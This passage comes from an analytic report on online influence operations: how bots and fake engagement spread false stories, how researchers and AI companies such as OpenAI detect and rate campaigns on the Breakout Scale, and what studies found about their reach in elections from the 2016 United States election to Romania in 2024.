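People may also take a high count as a sign that a claim is widely believed. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, point out that people tend to accept new information when they hear it from several sources. This is sensible if the sources are independent, but it fails if one contractor runs them all. They also cite earlier research in which people who could see one another's beliefs made more similar judgements and became more confident but less accurate.

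*AI swarms could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy*, an article from CASA, a German research centre on computer security, describes the danger as "synthetic consensus". It argues that people could come to believe that everyone holds a view, and adjust their own beliefs or behaviour to fit, even while they dispute the individual claims behind it. The article is a forecast about coordinated AI accounts and doesn't measure how many people today's fake accounts mislead in this way.

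In the spread model, convincing fake popularity would raise *r* by making each person who saw the story more likely to share it. A small rise matters most for stories that are already close to spreading by themselves. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 40 real shares to about 44, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 200 to 400. Fake popularity may therefore add far more shares to a strong story than to a weak one.

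### Getting the attention of large accounts

One share by an account with half a million real followers can spread a story further than thousands of shares by accounts that nobody follows. Operators try to get such shares by replying to large accounts or mentioning them. Shao and colleagues found one account that mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false claim about illegal immigrants voting. Across the 1,000 most viral stories in their data, the accounts that looked most automated tended to mention users with more followers.

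When a fake account replies to a large account, the large account's followers may read the reply even if its owner ignores it. The Riga researchers include an analysis by Cyabra, a company that looks for fake accounts. It found that newer operations increasingly comment under posts by journalists and influencers, whereas accounts in older operations posted on their own pages and mostly interacted with each other. Cyabra classed 22 per cent of 3,622 profiles as fake in a discussion about Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025. The analysis gives no error rate, so some of those profiles could be false positives.

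### Narrative laundering

Some operations make only limited use of fake accounts. In narrative laundering, an operator plants an invented story and passes it through intermediaries until real people repeat it without knowing where it came from. The name comes from money laundering, as do the names of its three stages: placement, layering and integration. The method is older than social media. In 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security service, planted a letter in an Indian newspaper claiming that the United States had created the AIDS virus, and later cited the letter as a source.

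In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) followed a modern example from start to finish. The story was that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York.

Placement is the first publication of the story. On 30 September 2023, a YouTube account with no earlier posts uploaded a video in which a woman said she had worked at the shop and Zelenska had got her fired. She showed what looked like a receipt. A week later, an Italian news site showed that the woman was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg.

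Layering moves the story to sources that look more credible. On 2 October, a news site in Burkina Faso reported the video, and at least four other African sites carried versions within hours. A Nigerian site listed its version among "sponsored content", but people who followed a link from social media wouldn't have seen that label. On 3 October, an anonymous account on X, whose 306 followers were all empty profiles, posted the Nigerian article nearly a dozen times in replies to right-leaning influencers. One of the influencers shared the story a day later in a thread that had almost 750,000 views, according to X's counter. More than three dozen Russian news outlets also reported it on 4 and 5 October, citing the Nigerian site.

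At the integration stage, sources that the target audience trusts repeat the story and real people share it widely. Users on X posted the Cartier story in English more than 20,000 times, mostly in communities that were already hostile to Ukraine. Mainstream Western media did not repeat it, and by 5 October some outlets were publishing fact-checks. In place of mainstream coverage, the operators used DC Weekly, a website that posed as a Washington newspaper. Its reporters were invented, and the one credited with the Cartier story was shown with a photograph of a real author who had no involvement. Linvill and Warren connected the site to at least twelve fabricated stories and thought it probably had links to the Russian government.

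The case is better evidence of how the operators arranged the sources than of whether the replies on X worked. By the time the story reached real users, it was backed by a Nigerian newspaper rather than an unknown YouTube account. A search for bots would have found only a minor part of the operation. An influencer who received one of the replies shared the story the next day, but it had already been on several websites for two days, and the influencer could have found it there.

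### Bots and false news on Twitter

Several research teams have used Twitter data to measure how much bots contribute to the spread of content. Shao and colleagues made the strongest case that bots matter. They analysed 13.6 million tweets from May 2016 to March 2017 and used Botometer, with a threshold of 0.5, to separate bots from humans. In a random sample of accounts that had shared at least one article in the dataset, they classed 6 per cent as bots, and these accounts posted 31 per cent of the tweets. Among the most active accounts, they classed 33 per cent as bots.

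Shao and colleagues also found that, for the 1,000 most viral stories, bots were especially common among the accounts that shared an article in the first few seconds. Humans did most of the later retweeting, and retweeted bots about as often as they retweeted other humans. Articles with more bot tweets also had disproportionately more human tweets, except for articles from fact-checking sites. They inferred that bots make a story more likely to go viral by exposing many people to it early.

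Early sharing by bots is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that automatically posts each new article from a website will always be among the first to share it, whether or not anyone notices. The timing analysis also covered only successful stories, so it can't show whether bots were less common at the start of stories that failed, which would be stronger evidence. Bot tweets and human tweets could be linked because operators prefer to promote stories that people already like. Botometer's false positives are also a problem, since the sample seems to have contained 915 accounts, and 6 per cent of that is only about 55.

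Even on these figures, accounts classed as human posted 69 per cent of the tweets. Yang, Torres-Lugo and Menczer (2020), in *Prevalence of Low-Credibility Information on Twitter During the COVID-19 Outbreak*, found the same pattern early in the pandemic. Bots posted and amplified links to dubious sources, but accounts that were probably human produced most of the volume.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, asked why false news spreads further than true news. They traced about 126,000 cascades (chains of retweets that start from one tweet) on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, using stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts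 that posted them.

To see whether bots were responsible, Vosoughi and colleagues used a detection program to remove them before running the analysis. False news still spread faster than true news. Putting the bots back sped up false and true news by about the same amount. The result also held when they used a second detection program, and when they removed every cascade that a bot had started, including the human retweets in it. They concluded that people cause the difference, possibly because false stories are more novel. In the spread model, people give false news a higher *r*.

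This study is consistent with bots making both true and false stories spread much further, though newspapers often misreport it as proof that bots don't matter. If bots help both kinds of story equally, they can't explain the difference in how the two spread, but they could still help an operator who wants to promote a particular false story.

Shao and colleagues argued that the two studies were compatible because Vosoughi and colleagues had examined only fact-checked stories, while their own data covered everything that the dubious websites published. They also objected that Vosoughi and colleagues had overlooked bots that reshare links first posted by humans. This objection is partly right, because removing all the bots removes those reshares but leaves in place any human retweets they prompted.

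### Bots compared with verified accounts

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, compared how much attention different kinds of account received on Twitter during the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017 (about 630,000 users) and the start of the Yellow Vest protests in France in late 2018 (about 880,000 users). They divided the accounts into unverified bots, humans, and a "media" group of verified accounts that behaved like bots, such as those of news organisations, journalists and public figures.

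The media group made up less than 1 per cent of the accounts but received far more retweets per account than bots or ordinary humans. Bots retweeted others more than chance would predict but did not receive comparable attention in return. They were retweeted more than ordinary humans, but only slightly more after the researchers adjusted for the number of followers and how often each account retweeted others.

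The classifier labelled about 40 per cent of the accounts as unverified bots, far above the usual estimates for Twitter. Political crises may attract bots, but many of these accounts probably belonged to very active people, so the comparison between bots and humans is doubtful. The finding about verified accounts is more reliable, because Twitter itself decided at the time which accounts were of public interest. That finding may not apply to X today, where people can pay for a badge.

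Bots can also matter as a group even if a typical bot does not. González-Bailón and De Domenico note that verified accounts were so few that they produced only a small fraction of the messages and attracted only a small fraction of the retweets. Bots were much more numerous and together interacted with more people. The researchers did not test whether bots can hijack hashtags or manipulate ranking, where they say bots may be more successful.

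### Simulated networks

Lou and colleagues studied manipulation in a simulated network, where they could add bots and observe the result. At each step, a simulated user either posts something new or reshares an item from a short feed. The more appealing an item is, the more likely the user is to reshare it. A human post's appeal equals its quality. Bot posts have zero quality but are at least as appealing as human posts, so users can't tell that they are worthless.

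Bots are harmless if no humans follow them. The average quality of what humans see falls abruptly once they follow about 1 per cent of the bots, and beyond that point the appeal of the bots' posts makes little difference. Targeting users with many followers does little extra damage when few humans follow the bots. When many do, it reduces the damage, because the bad content is concentrated in the feeds of a few large accounts and fewer ordinary users see it.

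This finding is compatible with the idea that operators should aim at large accounts, because Lou and colleagues measured the average quality of everything in the network. An operator promoting one story cares about how far that story spreads, and a single share from a large account could greatly increase its reach even if the average hardly changes.

The 1 per cent threshold is a property of the model, not a danger level for real platforms. The model also assumes answers to much of what people disagree about, since its bots produce only worthless posts and its humans cannot recognise them. Its most useful result is that real followers matter, and many fake accounts lack them. The X account that pushed the Cartier story had none. *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) made the simulation more realistic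 by running it on an actual follower network. *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, in Kiowa County Press, explains that fake accounts in that version gain followers by interacting believably with people in the community they are targeting. Gaining followers this way takes much more work than buying 1,000 shares.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Shao and colleagues found that bots can post a large share of the links to dubious websites, while González-Bailón and De Domenico found that an individual bot attracts much less attention than a well-known journalist. Neither result conflicts with the finding that people prefer to share false news.

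In their study of Brazilian politics, Bal and Pacheco describe bots as amplifiers because they mostly retweeted and replied. At the two lower bot-score thresholds, only 5 to 10 per cent of their tweets were original. The researchers also compared the topics of bot and human tweets in October 2018, the month of the presidential election. Bots concentrated on the winning candidate, Jair Bolsonaro, while humans discussed a wider range of candidates and issues. This comparison used the lowest threshold, which is the most likely to count real people as bots. More importantly, the researchers measured what the bots posted but not how humans responded, so the bots may have amplified Bolsonaro's message or may have reached only other bots.

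In the studies that did measure human sharing, removing bots from the dataset doesn't show what would have happened without them on Twitter, because any human shares the bots prompted stay in the data. Suppose a story gets 1,000 shares, 300 of them from bots. Removing the bots from the data leaves 700, and the data could look the same whether the people behind those shares found the story through bots or elsewhere. If they found it on a website, they would have shared it anyway, and the bots added only their own 300. If they all found it through a bot, or through someone who had, there would have been no shares without the bots.

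Researchers could test whether fake shares lead real people to share a post by publishing a set of similar posts, buying fake shares for a randomly chosen half, and comparing how many real people shared each half. The Riga team already buys fake engagement for its own posts, but it measures how much the platforms remove rather than how real users respond. Running the experiment with political falsehoods would mean deceiving real people, and Lou and colleagues give the ethical difficulty of such experiments as one reason for using a simulation instead.

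## What companies report about the operations they find

Much of the public record of recent influence operations comes from the companies whose services the operators used. A platform that removes a network of fake accounts sometimes publishes a takedown report. Since 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published similar reports when it bans customers who use its models for covert propaganda. A typical report covers who seems to have run the accounts, what the accounts did and how far their material spread. Companies have evidence about operators and their methods that nobody else has, but they usually publish much less about audiences.

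### What a company can see

A social media company can see its accounts' devices, internet addresses and login patterns, and the connections between accounts. DiResta (2026), who used to analyse takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that Twitter could use such signals to be confident that a network was operating from China. The signals did not always establish who ran the network, whether the Chinese government directed it, or whether it achieved anything.

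An AI company sees the instructions that operators give its models and sometimes their internal work reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, and they used VPNs to disguise their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. One group asked ChatGPT to polish its work reports, including one about Facebook that recommended building believable everyday personas, combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and keeping backup accounts. A user in the other group called the group's accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments.

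Even this evidence didn't show who had ordered the work. OpenAI thought the first group probably belonged to a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, but did not name the company or its clients. The second group's vocabulary suggested a link to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, employed its members.

Payment records can lead to a named person. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, reports that outside investigators found invoices for subscriptions to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The invoices were tied to a man coordinating activities in the Central African Republic for Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late businessman linked to the Internet Research Agency. AI companies hold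 billing records for their paying customers, though an operator can presumably pay through someone else.

AI companies can see little of the audience that an operation reaches. Once a customer copies a comment out of ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators have to find it on a public platform and rely on the same public counts as everyone else. In a case called Vague Focus, OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers. Someone had created it under another name in 2014, tweeted for three days and then left it inactive until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of a stolen account, so its followers may never have chosen to follow the operation.

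### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale has six categories for how far an operation's material has spread beyond its own accounts and platform.

| Category | What puts an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays on one platform and in one community | "Tech and Tariffs" (China-linked, 2026) |
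| Two | It uses several platforms but doesn't spread on them, or spreads to new communities on one platform | Social media comments of "Bogus Bylines" (Iranian, 2026) |
| Three | It uses several platforms and reaches real users there | International Burke Institute (Russian, 2026), at the low end |
| Four | News media outside the social platforms carry it | Articles of "Bogus Bylines" |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other public figures respond to it or repeat it | "Dark Clark" (Russian, 2026) |
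| Six | It leads to a change of policy, violence or other concrete action | None among OpenAI's published cases |

Most operations that OpenAI catches are at the bottom of the scale. None of its first five cases scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

The categories describe the route material takes and set no minimum audience. A politician's remark can put an operation in Category Five even if few people hear it. Many views, however, may not raise an operation's category. For example, the YouTube channel of Stop News, a Russian operation, showed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI (2025) saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or cited them in the media.

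The International Burke Institute is an example of a weak Category Three. It claimed to be an expert community in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from its website came from elsewhere online, some of them under the wrong author's name. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light, which suggests machine translation. Posts promoting the institute typically got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

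OpenAI gave the Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, two ratings because its two methods had such different results. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

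It is unclear how many people read the articles. One outlet had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but most followers of a page don't read any given article on it, and the stories often drew few comments or reactions. Some outlets were also easier to get into than others. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. The scale doesn't distinguish this from getting an article past an editor, which is harder.

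### Chinese campaigns about American technology

The group with the Facebook work report ran a campaign that OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and posted comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. For example, they used a genuine report from a regional newspaper to request comic strips about a power grid's capacity auction, which pays generators to have supply available. Accounts on X then posted the material beside links to real news stories.

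OpenAI found no evidence that the Data Center Bandwagon campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, but didn't give it a category. The Category One rating in the same report is for the second group's campaign, "Tech and Tariffs". The scale's lowest categories are partly defined by effort, so Data Center Bandwagon would belong in Category Two because it posted on several platforms, even if no real person had noticed it.

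The Tech and Tariffs operation produced short comments and cartoons that criticised American trade and technology policy. The operators specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and all the activity it assessed was on X.

OpenAI also said this campaign was likely connected to a set of X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had obtained their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had no prompts to support the connection and relied on the kind of coordination evidence that outside researchers use. The accounts repeatedly interacted with the campaign's accounts, and on one occasion both sets quoted the same post within a few hours.

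In late August 2026, X said it had identified a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. According to DiResta, about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and strain on the grid. Citing the larger figure as the size of a Chinese campaign against data centres would therefore exaggerate it about a thousandfold. Both figures measure effort and don't show how many people the accounts reached, which could be millions or almost none.

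### How Dark Clark reached Category Five

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* gave an operation the company's first Category Five rating. The operation, Dark Clark, was run from Russia and targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, which gave OpenAI an unusually full view of activity outside ChatGPT.

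One report described a trick in Peru in May 2026. The operators said they had emailed schools while posing as Lima's education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement around the Second World War, and many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event at a school. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

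The rating is based on the politician's response, which shows that the story travelled a long way. The evidence that the Russians caused it is less direct. OpenAI found press coverage that matched the operators' account, and the operators knew details that fit the coverage. But they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. There is also no evidence that the story changed opinion of Ukraine in Peru or Poland.

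The case also shows that the boundary of the scale's top category is unclear. Category Six covers concrete action, and a school that holds an event because of a forged instruction has arguably taken concrete action. OpenAI evidently read the category as meaning something more serious, but another investigator could reasonably have chosen Six.

Very little of this depended on bots. The Peruvian deception relied on a false email address, cooperative schools, and newspapers in two countries. The operation also used a fake persona called Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on relations between India and Latin America. The centre paid researchers in the region who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and it published more than 60 articles, many of them with original research. The operators also used AI to create fake material, but this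 was a minority of their work.

Some of the fakes also drew official attention. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes a fake recording of an employee of Bolivia's state water company, released during protests in May. The supposed employee said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. The denial is good evidence that officials noticed the claim and thought it worth answering, but it may also have spread the claim to people who hadn't heard it.

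OpenAI found that, among the 30 operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The finding is plausible and fits the Cartier story about Olena Zelenska. But if "further" means a higher category on the Breakout Scale, the finding is partly circular, because an operation enters Category Four by getting into the news. Comparing how many people saw each kind of material would be a better test.

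### What other companies publish

Meta still reports regularly on the networks it removes, but each report covered three months in early 2025 and six months by 2026. Google has listed the YouTube channels it removes in a regular bulletin, usually with only a sentence or two on each network's country and themes. Microsoft has named and tracked operations such as Storm-1516 that run mostly on other companies' platforms, where Microsoft cannot see account logins.

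Companies can sometimes add to what others know about an operation. After OpenAI shared what it knew about the Burke Institute, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta also reported that the operators had tried to put fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Brandt, a former American intelligence official, argues that AI companies should report on a regular schedule, as social media companies learned to do. The argument is stronger because operators can choose among AI suppliers. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI (2025) linked to the actor behind A2Z, one of OpenAI's own cases.

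Independent checking of these reports has declined. Platforms used to give researchers data on the accounts they had removed, and between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. Its researchers could follow an operation across several platforms, and sometimes their evidence didn't support a platform's description of it. They also investigated covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon, which an American company might have been reluctant to publicise on its own. Twitter released data on six networks that had targeted the 2022 midterm elections, and Elon Musk bought the company the next day. DiResta describes X's August 2026 announcement as its first public takedown in years, and blames the loss of outside scrutiny on politicians and activists who portrayed the work as censorship. She helped to run some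 of that work, so she is defending her own record, but the lack of shared data is a problem whoever caused it.

### Interests behind the reports

Companies choose which cases to publish, and sometimes they have a stake in the subject. Each of the two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June report attacked either data centres, which OpenAI needs, or American technology policy. In the report, OpenAI describes AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". It benefits when people associate its critics with China, so it has a reason to publicise these campaigns even though, as it acknowledged, neither attracted much genuine engagement. This does not make the evidence false, and OpenAI also acknowledged that the debate was legitimate.

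Security companies sell tools that detect fake accounts, so they have a commercial reason to find many of them. Platforms have the opposite incentive when they tell advertisers how many of their users are real. These incentives are good reasons to ask for an error rate and a sample of the accounts, though neither proves that a particular figure is wrong.

Operators also exaggerate their results to the people who pay them. Leaked plans and internal reports are valuable evidence of what an operation intended, but any figures in them for audience or impact need outside confirmation. OpenAI looked for press coverage of the events that Dark Clark's operators described, and so could distinguish some real successes from those the operators had wrongly claimed as their own.

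### Are only the failures getting caught?

DiResta mainly argues that the effort put into a campaign does not show that it had an impact. In her experience, the most important finding about an alarming foreign campaign was sometimes that it had spent months "yelling into the void". The published cases mostly support her, since few of OpenAI's cases have risen above Category Two.

Companies may mostly catch clumsy operations, in which case their reports would understate how often operations reach a wide audience. Suppose that 40 operations run in a year and eight of them reach a wide audience. If companies catch two of those eight and 24 of the other 32, their reports will show a success rate of two in 26, or about 8 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. But the reports could show the same rate if companies caught both kinds equally often and success really was that rare. Nobody can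 tell which explanation is right without knowing how many operations escaped detection.

Dark Clark partly supports the objection. Fact-checkers and officials had already noticed several of its stories, but NPR reports that nobody had previously attributed these campaigns to Russia. A false story that succeeds may therefore be easier to find without exposing the people behind it. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the operators were caught partly because they used AI as a shortcut. More careful operators could have written their own reports.

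But an operation may also reach few people partly because a company took it down. The Romanian network that Meta removed early, and some other small operations, might have grown if companies had left them alone, so their low reach doesn't show that the method could never have worked.

OpenAI's record also covers only people who use its models. In February 2026 it reported that China's "cyber special operations" emphasised Chinese open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers. Operators who do this send OpenAI no prompts, work reports or payments, so its investigators would have to find them through their public posts, as any outside researcher would.

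## Measured reach in elections

Estimates of how many voters an influence operation reached come mostly from four kinds of evidence: totals that some platforms have published from their own records, feeds that users agreed to share with academics, likes on posts that platforms released after removing a network, and the public view counts under posts. For most recent elections, journalists have only the view counts, which bots can inflate.

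### United States, 2016: the platforms' totals

After congressional hearings on the 2016 election, Facebook said that 126 million of its users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's content over two years. Twitter said that users had viewed the Agency's posts 288 million times between 1 September and 15 November 2016.

Facebook counted people and Twitter counted views, so the two figures are not comparable. Someone who viewed 50 of the Agency's posts would count once in Facebook's total and 50 times in Twitter's. Facebook's total also includes people who could have seen a post but scrolled past it or never opened the app that day. Twitter's total is probably too low, because the company later identified more of the Agency's accounts and did not update its view count.

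In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate from Twitter's figures how many people the campaign reached. They took the 288 million views as an extreme upper limit and the 1.4 million likes, retweets and replies, about one for every 200 views, as an extreme lower limit. The true number could be even lower, since one account can like hundreds of posts.

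Researchers estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one post from Russia's Internet Research Agency in their Twitter feeds during the eight months before the 2016 election. They found that 63 per cent of a sample of American users had such a post in their feeds, and applied that share to the 51 million American adults, about 21 per cent, who used Twitter at the time. A single post in eight months was enough for a person to be counted. Facebook had roughly 3.5 times as many American users, and the Agency seems to have reached a similar share of them.

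### What appeared in people's feeds

Eady and colleagues studied 1,496 people who answered surveys during the 2016 campaign and whose Twitter feeds they could examine. They searched these feeds for posts from Russian, Chinese, Iranian and Venezuelan influence operations and found 786,634, of which 86 per cent were Russian. They counted a post if it was in someone's feed, whether or not the person read it, so the study probably overstates what people saw.

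People in the sample had an average of about 450 Russian posts each in their feeds over the eight months, but hardly anyone had close to that number. The most exposed 1 per cent accounted for 70 per cent of the Russian posts, and the most exposed 10 per cent for 98 per cent. These percentages imply that about 15 people averaged more than 30,000 Russian posts each, while the least exposed 90 per cent averaged about ten.

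Eady and colleagues also counted posts from national news organisations and from politicians. The averages below are for the last month of the campaign, when the Agency was most active.

| Who posted | Posts per person per day | Share that went to the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| National news media | 106 | 24% |
| Politicians and candidates | 35 | 37% |
| Russian operation | 4 | 70% |

Even the average of four Russian posts a day overstates how many appeared in a typical user's feed. The median was zero in each week of that month.

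Few people followed the Agency's accounts directly. Most of its posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, and by election day retweets made up 75 to 80 per cent of the Agency's posts in people's feeds. Adding up the Agency's followers would therefore have missed most of its reach. Counting accounts would have been an equally poor way to estimate it, because 1 per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 per cent of the Russian posts in people's feeds.

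People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Because the Agency is thought to have encouraged disaffected left-wing voters to stay at home or back a third party, the researchers also checked whether strong Democrats were heavily exposed, and found no sign that they were. However, the sample included so few heavily exposed people that it could easily have missed a small community the Agency had singled out.

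### Opinions and votes in the same sample

Respondents gave their views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, at the start of the campaign and again just before the election. They also said where they thought Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton stood on each issue, so Eady and colleagues could measure how far apart people believed the candidates were. The researchers then tested whether these answers had changed more, or in a different direction, among people with more Russian posts in their feeds.

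The researchers found no meaningful relationship. Two of the estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither indicated greater polarisation. Because failing to find a relationship is only weak evidence that none exists, the researchers also calculated how large a relationship their data could rule out. For all but one of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out anything above a fifth of a standard deviation, which social scientists usually consider a small effect.

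For voting, the researchers compared each person's preference between Clinton and Trump in April with their vote in November. Exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump (90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78). The paper also gives the upper limit as a little under 0.7 points. Neither upper limit is very reassuring by itself, because Trump won the three states that decided the election by similar or smaller margins: about 0.2 points in Michigan, 0.7 in Pennsylvania and 0.8 in Wisconsin.

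But the estimate applies only to people who used Twitter. If Twitter users were about a fifth of the electorate, a rise of 0.78 points among them would have added only about 0.16 points to Trump's overall share. If those votes had all come from Clinton, the gap between the two candidates would have changed by about 0.3 points. That is more than the margin in Michigan but well below the margins in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and winning Michigan alone would not have made Clinton president.

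These results do not prove that the Agency had no effect, and the null result is especially hard to interpret because a handful of people accounted for most of the exposure. Eady and colleagues did not randomly assign exposure, so heavily exposed people may have differed from the rest in ways that hid an effect. They also did not study the Agency's activity on Facebook and Instagram, its images and videos, or the separate Russian theft of Democratic emails. Their evidence is stronger on the operation's audience than on its effect on votes. On Twitter, it mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

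### United States, 2022: tweets that nobody liked

Before the 2022 midterm elections, Twitter removed six networks, three of which it linked to China and three to Iran. According to DiResta, the networks had posted 705,864 tweets between them, and 592,333 of those (84 per cent) had no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. Her team at Stanford and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab concluded that the networks had mostly failed to achieve meaningful reach. Real Americans overwhelmingly dominated the conversations the networks were trying to enter.

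Likes are a crude substitute for views. People rarely react to tweets they see, so a tweet with no likes may still have had an audience. If one view in 200 leads to a reaction, as in Twitter's figures for 2016, a tweet that 50 people saw has about a 78 per cent chance of getting no reaction. If each of the 592,333 unliked tweets had been seen 50 times, the total would be nearly 30 million views. The real total was probably much lower, since many fake accounts have hardly any followers, but it can't be calculated from likes.

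Some of the likes on the other tweets may also have come from fake accounts. The figures cover only Twitter, but a few of the Iranian accounts were also active on Reddit.

The 2022 data is especially useful because it includes the unsuccessful tweets. Journalists and researchers who find an operation because one of its posts went viral see an unusually successful part of it. Because the analysts had all 705,864 tweets, they could see that the one with 31,303 engagements was exceptional.

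### United States, 2024: influence and interference

In 2025, American intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment of foreign activity in the 2024 presidential election. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports the assessment's conclusions, citing several people familiar with it. The agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary successfully interfered, but they concluded that Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns. Russia's was the most significant and tried to help Donald Trump and damage Kamala Harris, while China targeted particular races.

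The two conclusions are compatible because officials give "interference" a narrow meaning. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, James Lindsay defines interference as covert foreign efforts to disrupt the conduct of an election or the counting of ballots. Influence operations, by contrast, try to shape what voters think, what candidates say or how parties operate. An intelligence agency can therefore report that nobody interfered in an election even if foreign propaganda reached millions of voters.

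The agencies' finding is not evidence that the propaganda failed, either. Lindsay explains that American government investigations have focused on how common influence operations are and how they work. Investigators cannot isolate the effect of one operation because too many other things affect how people vote.

Bomb threats are a difficult case under the narrow definition. Lindsay lists threats to polling places as a form of interference, and PolitiFact reported that hoax threats briefly stopped voting at two polling places in Georgia in 2024. The state's chief election official described the threats as "of Russian origin", and the FBI said that threats in several states had come from Russian email domains. The agencies may not have blamed the Russian government, since anyone can use a Russian email domain, or they may have thought the delay too short to count as successful interference.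 The assessment was still classified in September 2026, so outsiders could not check how it dealt with these threats.

Figures for the reach of the 2024 campaigns come mainly from public view counters and vary widely. The newspaper Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that posts containing a staged Russian video attacking Harris had 7 million views on X, and that another video, of an invented assault on someone at a Trump rally, had millions. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024), from the Atlantic Council group that worked on the 2022 data, found that none of the fake videos about election fraud it examined had reached 7,000 views.

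Seven million views means far fewer than 7 million people, because X counts repeat views by the same person. The total may also include views from outside the United States and views of posts debunking the video. The fraud videos had much smaller numbers, and even these were partly fake. One post had 291 likes but no replies or reposts. Others had more than 100 likes and reposts, nearly all from a bot network that also promoted cryptocurrency.

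These examples can't be averaged to estimate the whole campaign's reach. Microsoft, which publicised the Harris video, was picking out Russian work that had attracted attention. A fair average would have to include every video the operators made, even those nobody watched.

### Romania, 2024: an annulled election

In Romania, allegations about a social media campaign led a court to cancel a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. Most polls had put him in single figures, and he had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president, Klaus Iohannis, published declassified summaries from the intelligence services. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

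The domestic intelligence service alleged that a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts had promoted Georgescu and become very active in the two weeks before the vote. It also alleged that one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. Other officials described a campaign in which influencers were paid to talk about the ideal president without naming anyone, and compared it with a Russian operation in Ukraine.

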